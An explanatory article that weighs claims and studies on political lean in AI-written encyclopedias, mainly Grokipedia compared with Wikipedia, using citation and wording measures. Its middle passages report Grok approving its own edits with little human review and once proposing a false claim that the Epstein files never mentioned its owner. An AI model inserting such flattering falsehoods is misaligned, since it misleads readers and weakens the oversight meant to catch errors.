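# Do AI-written encyclopedias lean politically? The claims, the evidence, and tests with controlled editorial personas

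## What are AI-written encyclopedias, and why are they accused of political bias?

An AI-written encyclopedia is a reference work written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and writes by doing so repeatedly. The best known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI put online on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since 2001. Musk presented it as a way to correct Wikipedia's alleged left-wing bias. Within days, reporters were accusing Grokipedia of leaning to the right.

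Both charges are about lean, or slant, which is a text's systematic tendency to favour one political side. One slanted article does not establish such a tendency. Lean is also relative to a baseline, so a text that leans right of Wikipedia may not lean right of the average voter.

Grokipedia is one of several AI-written encyclopedias. LLMpedia, a research project, has language models write articles from memory, and Halupedia began as an attempt to pollute the text on which AI companies train their models. Chatbots also write something close to an encyclopedia entry when a user asks for one, but nobody keeps the result as a fixed text. Encyclopedias with an open political purpose are older than all of these. Conservapedia, which has human authors, was launched in 2006 to correct the same alleged bias in Wikipedia.

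### How a language model produces an article

An AI-written article on a new minimum-wage law begins when a person or program adds the law to the list of subjects. The model then drafts an outline, with sections on the law's history and provisions, and perhaps one on lost jobs and another on higher pay. If the system uses retrieval, software searches for outside documents and passes extracts to the model, which draws on them while it writes. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it can write from its weights (the numbers fixed by training). It fills in the outline section by section. Afterwards, the same model or another one can edit the article when news breaks or a reader complains.

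Each of these steps is a generation stage, and a political lean can enter at any of them. An outline with a heading for lost jobs but none for higher pay tilts the article before the model writes its first sentence. A search that returns papers mostly from one side's think tanks can also tilt it, even if the model summarises those papers faithfully. Someone who reads only the finished text cannot tell which stage introduced the lean.

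xAI has told outsiders little about how these stages run at Grokipedia, and the main account is Musk's own. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, quotes what Musk said on a podcast four days after the launch. His team had told Grok, xAI's chatbot, to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok was to research the public internet, correct mistakes and supply more context. On this account many Grokipedia articles did not start from a blank page and an outline at all. They started as Wikipedia articles, and the searching and rewriting came on top.

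### Grokipedia from launch to version 0.3

Musk credits the idea to David Sacks, who was advising the Trump administration on AI and cryptocurrency, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch*. At a podcast conference in September 2025, Musk described how Grok took in Wikipedia and other sources, and Sacks suggested publishing the resulting knowledge as "Grokipedia". Musk announced the project on X, his social network, on 30 September, promising "a massive improvement over Wikipedia" that anyone could use without limits, according to The Hill's *Musk says xAI building ‘Grokipedia’ after criticizing Wikipedia*. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports that he then delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda".

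The site launched as version 0.1. The day after, its landing page listed 885,279 articles (Michigan Public, 2025), compared with more than seven million in the English Wikipedia. Arab News reported that Musk said the site was already better than Wikipedia and that version 1.0 would be "10X better".

Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first comprehensive comparison of the two sites, found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than their Wikipedia counterparts but highly derivative of them. This was true whether or not the articles carried a notice of the Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse Wikipedia's text if they credit it. Tuquero ran the Grokipedia article "Monday" through a plagiarism checker and got a 96 percent match. Indicator, a publication that examined the site, found that over half of the entries largely follow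 Wikipedia, while a smaller portion, often on more sensitive topics, had been significantly rewritten. Any political difference between the two encyclopedias should therefore be mostly in the rewritten entries, and an average over all articles would understate it.

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly, but registered users can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Under version 0.2, released on 21 November 2025, Grok reviews these suggestions and adds the approved ones to the text. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that each suggestion is marked "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and that approved ones are finally marked "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. In the first months, the median time to a decision was about three minutes.

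Grok soon became the main contributor as well as the reviewer. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, which found that Grok's own suggestions surged in December 2025 and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70 percent it accepted from people. Its suggestions could be badly wrong. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch did so several times.

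DiResta and Robertson find a lower share for Grok, 57.8 percent of all edit requests in a sample of 34,519 pages, but their count runs into the summer of 2026 and includes months in which only people were submitting requests. The human requests are also concentrated, with thirteen users making 42.6 percent of them. Nobody has established those users' politics. Of all submissions, human and machine, 97 percent are tagged as updating information, which suggests that few are openly political disputes.

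On 14 March 2026, xAI seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia. The logs tie each suggestion to a particular passage, and the rewrite broke many of those ties, so the site began to list as rejected some suggestions that Grok had accepted months before. The Tow Center's archive holds ten approved edits from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. Anyone who uses the logs to study Grokipedia's editing has to account for these changes in status. Any comparison based on articles from November 2025 also describes text that xAI has since largely replaced.

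Grok's own suggestions then tailed off between March and mid-April, and after about 24 April the site stopped accepting or rejecting suggestions. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, DiResta and Robertson submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. It also stayed in the queue. The largest political entries of both American parties had stalled, but so had the page of a second-division football club, which makes a political motive unlikely. Of roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April, none showed a change in the body text. By the time they published in August, the site had grown to more than six million articles and 13,002 suggestions were waiting.

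Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again checking some entries and processing users' suggestions. Version 0.3 followed immediately, with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). By then xAI had become SpaceXAI.

### The charge, as each side puts it

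Musk once praised Wikipedia, according to the German broadcaster DW, but by September 2025 he was calling it "Wokepedia". Sacks made the complaint most fully, in a post that the writer Molly White reproduced. He wrote that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased" and that "an army of left-wing activists maintain the bios and fight reasonable corrections". He added that it ranked high in Google's results and that AI companies now trusted it as training material, which would spread the bias further. White (2025) answered that nobody forces AI companies to train on Wikipedia, which addresses his last point but not the charge of bias.

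McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sets out a more careful version of the charge without endorsing it. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to summarise the best available sources faithfully and proportionally, not to find a midpoint between political camps. Conservatives have argued for decades that universities, science and the mainstream press lean left. Someone who believes that will find the same lean in Wikipedia, which summarises what those institutions publish, even where every editor has followed the rules honestly. This is what Musk meant by calling Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda".

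The proposed remedy is a different idea of neutrality, under which an encyclopedia should present any widely held view on its own terms, regardless of its standing in established sources. Musk also claims that a fully automated encyclopedia has no volunteers with agendas. After the launch, he said the goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the ...".

Some of this has support from people who are not on Musk's side. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, compared his own biographies on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found no errors in Wikipedia's article, but also no criticism of his work. He credits Grokipedia with adding content that Wikipedia lacks and with bringing balance to some articles that need it, though he would give its prose a D.

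Critics base their case on particular articles. Dezső discusses several from Grokipedia in *Elon Musk's latest move*, written for the Hungarian site Lakmusz. The entry on "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately eliminating white people through migration and forced assimilation, called it simply a theory, gave it an "empirical basis", and blamed its poor reputation on the ideological bias of the media and academics. The entry on Pizzagate, the 2016 story that prominent Democrats ran a paedophile ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria, did not acknowledge that the story is unfounded. It treated the debunkings as "fact-checking efforts" without conclusive evidence, though the pizzeria's owner says the building has no basement. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, calls Grokipedia the "teach the controversy" encyclopedia and objects to its page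 on vaccines and autism, which prominently featured discredited authors with retracted papers.

A supporter of the second idea of neutrality could answer that these pages are meant to present minority views on their own terms. That defense works better for a question like whether a tax is fair, where an encyclopedia can let each side speak for itself, than for a factual question like whether a pizzeria has a basement. An article that leaves such a factual question open misinforms its readers under either idea of neutrality.

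The critics also distrust Grokipedia's owner, Musk. He had Grok's answers altered case by case, according to a New York Times analysis cited by CJR, and McGrady concludes that neutrality at Grokipedia is whatever Musk says it is. This is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't measure bias in the articles.

### False statements, framing and selection

These complaints concern factual errors, framing or selection, and critics of both encyclopedias often fail to distinguish between them. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress and what vocabulary to use, and it can differ between two texts that are both true. Selection is the choice of which subjects, people, facts and sources to include.

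An invented pair of sentences shows framing by itself:

- The new law ends a ten-year rent freeze and gives landlords relief, with increases of up to 5 percent a year.
- The new law ends a ten-year rent freeze and exposes tenants to increases of up to 5 percent a year.

Both sentences describe the same law and the same freeze, with the same length and ceiling. A fact-checker would approve either one, but most readers could guess which a landlords' association would prefer.

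Almost all of PolitiFact's examples are false statements or poor sourcing. Besides "Monday", which had no references where Wikipedia's version had 22, Tuquero found a wrong book chapter in the entry on the "culminating point", a concept in military theory, and Instagram videos among the references for "Hello", a song by Adele. The entry on the Canadian singer Feist gave May 2021 as the date of her father's death, citing a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs. None of these errors favours a political party, and neither does Grokipedia's second article on Adair, which merges him with a baseball player of the same name. In the article that is really about him, Adair counted 32 errors, only seven of which looked made up. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and one of its best-known critics, traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. In *Grokipedia*, he blames the lack of human judgment to question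 a source when it conflicts with others.

Errors can favor one political side. According to Dezső, the historian Richard Evans found that the entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated distortions that Speer had spread and a 2017 biography had corrected. In her own entry, DiResta found the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. But a high error count shows only that an encyclopedia is unreliable. To show that it leans politically, someone has to sort the errors by whom they help and find that one side benefits more.

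Selection is the hardest of the three to notice, because the reader would have to know what is missing. Dezső, following The Atlantic, notes that Grokipedia's biography of Musk leaves out his maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, who openly held racist and anti-democratic views, and that Haldeman had no entry of his own. Wikipedia's article on Musk mentions Haldeman but not his views, which appear in a separate article about him. Comparing only the two Musk articles would show that Grokipedia omits Haldeman, but not that only Wikipedia had a separate article describing his views.

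A single decision about what to include is also hard to interpret politically. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, refused an interview with a Fox News host over what she called his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". CJR found that Grok proposed adding the episode to her entry, then rejected its own proposal as a "minor interpersonal conflict". Some readers will see this as protecting the Fox host, and others as leaving out trivial news. Deciding which reading is right would require comparing how Grok treated many similar episodes on both political sides.

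Choosing sources is an earlier form of selection. McGrady asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks its sources and got a table in which official records, government documents and posts by verified X users often rank equal to or above peer-reviewed articles. For historical events, the table lists the Kremlin's website as a high-priority source. The table is weak evidence of how the software works, because a chatbot generates a description of its own workings the same way it generates any other text. McGrady also doubts the table's reliability, but he takes it as a sign of how the developers want Grokipedia to look.

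Reporters found the articles on white genocide, Pizzagate and Speer by checking topics where they expected problems. That method is sensible for finding bad articles but doesn't reliably measure a political lean across six million of them. Sacks's complaint about Wikipedia's biographies is not based on any count. Measuring a lean would require a fixed sample, a fixed method and a baseline. Most of the critics compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia, but Musk and Sacks dispute Wikipedia's neutrality.

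## Is Wikipedia a neutral baseline?

Nearly every study of Grokipedia measures it against Wikipedia, which shows where Grokipedia stands politically only if Wikipedia's own position is known. Researchers have tried to determine that position since at least 2012, and most place the English Wikipedia somewhat to the left of the American political centre. How far left depends heavily on what they count, and some of it is not bias under Wikipedia's own definition of neutrality.

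### Neutrality as a summary of sources

Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View (NPOV) policy requires editors to summarise the best sources faithfully and in proportion. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) is a guide written mostly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site. It splits the policy into tone and weight. On tone, editors must not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." On weight, they must give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The article on the Earth should therefore give almost no room to the belief that it is flat, though that belief can have its own article.

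Suppose nine out of ten reliable sources on a tax cut conclude that it raised the deficit, while half of voters believe the opposite. An editor who follows Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives most of the space to the first view. The article is neutral by Wikipedia's definition, but those voters may still find it slanted.

The policy also separates bias from reliability. A government website gives only the official side, but editors may cite it as a reliable source for the government's position. A proposal in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, would give all language editions one short common version of the policy. It too defines an article as a summary of what reliable sources contain.

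Wikipedia's neutrality depends heavily on which sources its editors count as reliable. English Wikipedia has a page of "perennial sources" that records editors' conclusions about outlets they often argue over. AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets, looked up 29 right-leaning ones. Editors had classed 22 of them as "generally unreliable" or worse and had reached no consensus on another five. Of the outlets that AllSides places on the left, 84 percent were "generally reliable". In *Nine Theses*, Sanger calls the page a blacklist. He wants to abolish it and let editors cite any outlet as long as they tell readers how different groups regard it.

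Johnson and colleagues reply that the page summarizes past discussions and binds nobody. Its verdicts can also be narrow. Editors accept Forbes articles by staff but not by outside contributors, and they accept HuffPost on subjects other than politics. The guide also cites a finding that only 23 percent of articles use any source from the page. That limits how much the page can explain about Wikipedia as a whole, but political articles probably depend on the news media more than most.

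The AllSides count may arise because editors judge right-leaning outlets more harshly or because those outlets get more things wrong. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, tried to separate these explanations. Of 29.3 million citations from the English Wikipedia of May 2020, they matched 16.6 percent to a score for the outlet's political lean, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average score was −0.51, and the lean to the left appeared across nearly all subject areas. It remained after they controlled for each outlet's factual reliability, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

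This is decent evidence that accuracy alone does not explain the lean. But the score measures the politics of an outlet's Facebook followers, and a newspaper with liberal readers can still publish a neutral report. Editors would also produce an average of −0.51 if they cited at random from a press whose own average was −0.51. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish a lean in what the press publishes from a lean in what editors choose to cite, because the two call for different remedies.

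### Counting the parties' phrases

The best-known measurements are based on the wording of the articles. *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) uses a method that two economists devised for newspapers. It starts with the 1,000 phrases that best separated Democrats from Republicans in the 2005 Congressional Record. A politician who says "death tax" is probably a Republican, and one who calls the same thing the "estate tax" is more likely a Democrat. An article's score is negative if it uses more of the Democrats' phrases and positive if it uses more of the Republicans'.

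They gathered the January 2011 versions of 70,668 articles on American politics. Only 28,382 contained any of the phrases, and fewer than 4 percent of all the articles contained more than ten, so most scores depend on a few phrases. The articles that could be scored averaged −0.09, a slight Democratic lean, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so they differed from each other far more than their average differed from zero. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16, while those on trade averaged 0.06, a slight Republican lean.

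The lean shrank from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 by 2010. Most of that change came from new articles rather than from editors correcting old ones. Articles created in 2002 still averaged −0.29 in 2010, whereas those created from 2004 onwards started out between −0.03 and −0.05.

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018), a second study, compared Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica, whose authors are chosen experts, using 3,918 pairs of articles on the same subjects from June 2012. Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic and Wikipedia leaned further, but the gap was only about 0.01 when article length was held constant. Their slant did not differ significantly in 19 of 23 subject categories, and on immigration Wikipedia was more Republican than Britannica.

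Article length mattered more than who wrote the text. The average Wikipedia article in the sample had 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778, which leaves more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The same articles therefore support opposite conclusions about which encyclopedia is more neutral, depending on whether slant is measured per article or per word. Anyone comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, whose articles are even longer, also has to choose between these measures.

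The 2018 study is also the usual source for the claim that editing by many people removes bias. Articles with twice as many revisions had slant scores about 0.01 closer to zero, whichever way they leaned, even after the two economists controlled for article length and Britannica's slant on the same subject. But they were comparing different articles at a single point in time, and heavily revised articles are about famous subjects, which may differ in other ways. In their 2012 study, they followed the same articles over time and found that revision changed little. There is good evidence that heavily revised articles are less slanted, but weaker evidence that revision is the cause.

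Both studies describe Wikipedia as it was more than fourteen years ago. The zero point on their scale lies between the vocabularies of two American parties in 2005, and a Canadian reader has no particular reason to regard that point as neutral.

### Sentiment towards left and right

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) used a newer tool, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to measure sentiment in a 2022 copy of Wikipedia. Rozado wrote the report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He took 1,628 terms with political associations, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and media organisations, and drew up to 200 paragraphs that mentioned each one. GPT-3.5 labelled the sentiment towards the person or organisation as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). With a few terms added as a check, this produced 175,205 labels.

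Rozado found a "mild to moderate tendency" in Wikipedia to attach more negative sentiment to figures on the right. The tendency appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for prime ministers of Western countries, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks. Rozado suggests that British politics may be less polarised.

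In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a review in The Signpost, Bayer (2024) credits Rozado with publishing the data and with taking most of the names from existing lists, which prevents cherry-picking. Bayer also finds that Rozado seems not to have checked GPT-3.5's labels against those of human raters. This matters because GPT-3.5 gave positive or negative labels to at least two paragraphs that don't take a side. Both are about the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. The paragraph labelled positive gives the institute's location, founders and stated mission, and the one labelled negative mentions that a union has often clashed with the institute.

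Rozado checked the labels on terms whose connotations nearly everyone shares, and Nelson Mandela came out positive and Joseph Goebbels negative. This shows that the labels work, but also that they reflect what a person did as well as how the editors wrote about it. Even a neutrally worded article on Goebbels would score negative. If the right-leaning politicians on the list had been in more scandals during those years, an accurate and neutrally worded encyclopedia would show the gap that Rozado found. Without such a difference, the gap would be harder to justify. Rozado's report doesn't establish whether there was one.

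Bayer also questions Rozado's assumption that a fair encyclopedia would show equal average sentiment for left and right. An imbalance can reflect the subject rather than the editors' bias. Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, is 97 percent male, and few people would ask its editors to balance it, because it accurately records who won.

### Measurements from 2026

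Two recent studies of Grokipedia also contain figures for Wikipedia alone. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. They counted 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Ratings were more favourable for politicians from socially liberal parties, which fits the older findings and extends them beyond the United States.

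The 29.7 percent figure means little by itself. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral and Claude only 25 percent, so a different panel of models would have produced a very different figure. A model that reads only one article also cannot reliably judge whether each view gets due weight, since that depends on sources outside the article. Nearly all commercial models have also been trained on Wikipedia, so they may have learned its tone as the normal one. Vlahos and colleagues say their results are not an absolute measure of bias.

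Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a text classifier to estimate how likely it is that the writer of each sentence in a politician's biography supports conservatives or liberals. They compared these estimates with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. On Wikipedia, biographies of more conservative politicians seemed to have more conservative writers, with a slope of 0.210 per unit of the voting score.

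At least much of that pattern is more likely to come from the articles' subjects than from conservatives writing about conservatives and liberals about liberals. A biography of an opponent of abortion has to mention opposition to abortion, and the classifier reacts to the subject. Koch and Posztos say their classifier cannot distinguish describing a position from taking a side, and they interpret only the differences between the two encyclopedias.

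### Sanger, Congress and the replies

Sanger's criticism of Wikipedia goes beyond what these studies measure. The Signpost (2025) reported that in September 2025, after more than two decades of little editing, he announced his return on his user page with nine proposals for reform. He argues that Wikipedia has come to favour the perspective of a Western ruling class that is "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". Counting the phrases of two American parties would miss most of this, because academics and secular people vote for both.

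Sanger wants a neutrality policy under which articles take no side on divisive subjects "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". He would also allow competing articles on one subject, each from a declared point of view. DiResta gives the example of separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on abortion. Measurement can't show whether Sanger's standard or Wikipedia's present policy is better.

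In 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger for canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to influence the site's discussions. 404 Media quotes him as saying that a "mob" had blocked him for trying to bring in "an intellectually diverse group of thinkers and editors". Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defends the ban because outside invitations select who takes part, and other editors can't see this happening. The dispute is about who gets to edit, so it is poor evidence for or against the neutrality of the articles.

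The same goes for the inquiry in the US House of Representatives. On 27 August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, the Republican chairs of the House Oversight Committee and one of its subcommittees, wrote to the head of the Wikimedia Foundation (House Oversight Committee, 2025). They asked for records on coordinated editing by foreign states and by people at universities, and for identifying details, including IP addresses, of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had acted against. Their examples were anti-Israel and pro-Kremlin material, and they did not allege a general lean to the left. The Foundation confirmed that it was reviewing the request but gave no further details (NBC Palm Springs, 2025).

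Taha Yasseri (2025), of Trinity College Dublin, also defends Wikipedia, but he accepts that it inherits the biases of the media and universities it cites, and that people who volunteer to edit it tend to share values and often politics. He argues that the site keeps its disputes in the open, where anyone can read the edit history and object.

### What "to the right of Wikipedia" can mean

Suppose a study puts Grokipedia three points to the right of Wikipedia on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), with zero as the centre. At least three hypothetical pairs of positions would produce that gap.

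| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Gap | Closer to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left of centre | −5 | −2 | 3 | Grokipedia |
| On opposite sides | −1 | +2 | 3 | Wikipedia |
| Both right of centre | +1 | +4 | 3 | Wikipedia |

With the first pair, Musk would be right that Grokipedia is less biased than Wikipedia. With the second, he would be right about Wikipedia's lean but wrong that Grokipedia is less biased, because Grokipedia would be farther from the centre on the other side. With the third, he would be wrong about both. A study that compares only the two texts can't distinguish these cases, because the gap between the texts is the same in every row.

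The measurements of Wikipedia make the third row unlikely for American politics. They don't show which of the first two rows applies, because a phrase score of −0.09 and a citation score of −0.51 are in different units, and neither converts into the units of a study of Grokipedia. Comparing Wikipedia with Britannica doesn't solve the problem either. Johnson and colleagues point out that there is no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with, and that differences from an encyclopedia set up to have another point of view may be trivial.

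The scale's zero point can also move. Wikipedia's other co-founder, Jimmy Wales, guessed in 2006 that its editors were slightly more liberal than the average American, because English speakers worldwide are. He called it "preposterous" to demand that the editors match the US population. If Wales was right about English speakers, moving the centre from the American average to the average for English speakers worldwide would shift both encyclopedias to the right by the same amount. A pair in the first row could then move to the second, even though neither encyclopedia had changed.

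## Do the sources that Grokipedia cites lean to one side?

The news outlets that Grokipedia cites mostly lean left, as Wikipedia's do, but less strongly. Grokipedia also takes a larger share of its citations from unreliable websites and, on famous subjects, a smaller share from scholarship. Researchers studied citations early because they are easy to count and rating lists already cover thousands of outlets. But these lists rate whole outlets, and an article can lean differently from the outlets it cites.

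### How a list of links becomes a score

A program collects an article's external links and keeps only the domain of each, such as bbc.com. It then looks up each domain in a rating list. Some lists rate political lean, others rate reliability, and Media Bias/Fact Check rates both. The article's score is the average rating of its citations, so an outlet cited three times counts three times.

Suppose an article on a minimum-wage law has five citations, and the list rates outlets from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A shorter version of the article drops one of the citations.

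| Cited page | Rating | Original | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning newspaper, on the vote | −0.6 | yes | yes |
| Same newspaper, on the law's first year | −0.6 | yes | no |
| News agency | 0 | yes | yes |
| Right-leaning business paper | +0.4 | yes | yes |
| Government statistics office | none | yes | yes |
| **Average of rated citations** | | **−0.20** | **−0.07** |

The statistics office has no rating, so the original's score is the average of the other four citations. Dropping one newspaper report moves the score 0.13 to the right, although nobody has added a right-leaning source. Conversely, if an editor replaces the statistics office with an unrated conservative think tank, the score stays at −0.20 even though the sourcing has moved to the right.

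A single citation affects an article's score more when few of its sources have ratings. An article whose only rated sources are at −0.6 and +0.4 scores −0.10, and its score rises to +0.40 if it loses the first. Averaging over thousands of articles evens out such changes if they are random, but it doesn't correct the error that arises if the unrated sources lean to one side.

### The political lean of cited news

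The largest study of lean in Grokipedia's sources is *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Yasseri is the Dublin researcher who has defended Wikipedia's openness. He and Mohammadi took the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found usable Grokipedia counterparts for 17,790. They downloaded the pages between 5 and 11 November 2025, when Grokipedia was at version 0.1.

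They combined eight measures of similarity, covering vocabulary, phrases, meaning and style, into one score for each pair. The pairs fell into two groups, 34 percent in which the Grokipedia article was very close to Wikipedia's and 66 percent in which it differed considerably. They then rated the cited news outlets from −1 to +1 and subtracted each Wikipedia article's average rating from its Grokipedia counterpart's.

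The lean of the sources hardly changed among the close pairs. Among the divergent pairs, it moved right on average, though many individual articles moved left. The shift did not put Grokipedia right of centre, because the news outlets it cited most often in the divergent articles were still mostly left-leaning. *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), from the researchers' university, Trinity College Dublin, describes the two sites' political leaning as similar overall.

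If we accept this scale's zero point as the political centre, both encyclopedias cite news sources that are left of centre, but Grokipedia's are closer to the centre. That gives some support to Musk's claim to have corrected a left-wing bias, at least for cited news. Mohammadi and Yasseri instead emphasise that the change is uneven. Articles that Grok largely copied from Wikipedia keep Wikipedia's sourcing, so Grokipedia has not corrected the lean in all its articles.

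Having fewer references doesn't seem to shift the average lean to the right by itself. Grokipedia has about 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. The close pairs offer a rough check, because they have a similar gap (21 against 34) in articles of almost the same length, yet the lean of their sources barely differs between the two sites. The shift in the divergent articles more likely comes from which outlets Grok cites there, although the two groups also cover different subjects.

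The cited sources shifted furthest to the right in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the topics where the two encyclopedias' texts differed most, but not among those with the largest rightward shifts in sources. An earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), listed politics, history and religion in its abstract, but religion, history, languages and business in its results section. Only religion and history appear in all three lists, so the evidence for a shift is most secure for those two topics. Language models sorted the articles into topics, mainly by title, and a title such as "Crusades" could plausibly go under either religion or history.

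### Reliable and unreliable sources

A source's reliability is separate from its politics. *What did Elon change?*, by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, covers 883,858 articles, almost the whole site as it stood between 28 and 30 October 2025. This was also version 0.1. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, but the study was independent of both.

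The study measured the reliability of sources in two ways. The first used the ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources page. "Generally reliable" outlets made up 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's, while "generally unreliable" outlets made up 5.4 percent and 2.9 percent, respectively. The second used scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had compiled from expert ratings of news sites. Domains scoring at least 0.6 made up 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's.

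The expert scores are more persuasive than the ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources page because they don't come from Wikipedia's editors, and they show a gap in the same direction. Wikipedia should do well by the page's ratings, since its editors consult them when they write. The editors have also classed as unreliable most of the right-leaning outlets that AllSides looked up, so an encyclopedia that cites more of those outlets will look less reliable by these ratings even if its articles are accurate.

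Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 of InfoWars, a conspiracy website. Wikipedia's versions of the same articles cited neither. These citations are alarming in an encyclopedia, but they are a tiny share of the total. The 12,522 citations of domains in the lowest reliability band make up about 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations, which implies a total of roughly 40 million. Stormfront and InfoWars together therefore account for about two citations in every million. Grokipedia did not reliably exclude such sites, but the citations are too rare to be much evidence of how a typical article is sourced.

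The share of articles that cite a blacklisted source can mislead in the other direction, because longer articles have more citations and so more chances to include one. Sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted appear in 5.5 percent of Grokipedia articles, nine times the figure for Wikipedia. But Grokipedia's articles are much longer, which gives it nearly twice as many citations in total. If one citation in 1,000 is to a blacklisted site, an article with 100 citations has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and an article with 200 has an 18 percent chance. The share of all citations is the fairer comparison. Blacklisted sites make up 0.04 percent of Wikipedia's citations and a little over 0.1 percent of Grokipedia's, nearly four times as much.

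Grokipedia's entries on current members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also tend to have a lower share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's and a higher share of low-quality ones. This finding is about each legislature as a whole. It would be evidence of a political lean only if the entries on one party's members had worse sources than those on another's.

The weak sources do not all lean to one side either. Among the domains that Wikipedia almost never cites, Grokipedia cited the American right-wing site Breitbart 566 times and the Indian right-wing magazine Swarajya 6,369 times. It also cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times 2,903 times and Ancient Origins, a site that critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, 7,665 times. Looser standards explain this mixture better than a preference for the American right, although both could contribute.

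### Which institutions stand behind the articles

Ratings of news outlets don't cover most of what an encyclopedia cites. In *Epistemic Substitution* (2025, revised October 2026), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert sorted every citation in 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles by type of source. They chose Wikipedia's most-revised articles and collected both texts in September 2026, when Grokipedia was still at version 0.2 and had probably changed little since the spring.

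| Kind of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% |

These categories don't indicate political lean. The Brookings Institution and the Heritage Foundation, for example, are both think tanks, but they would usually recommend different policies. The larger share for think tanks and campaign groups creates more opportunity for political lean, but the table can't show in which direction. The table does show that even if a list of news outlets rated every news report and opinion piece, about two thirds of Grokipedia's citations would have no rating, compared with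 just over half of Wikipedia's.

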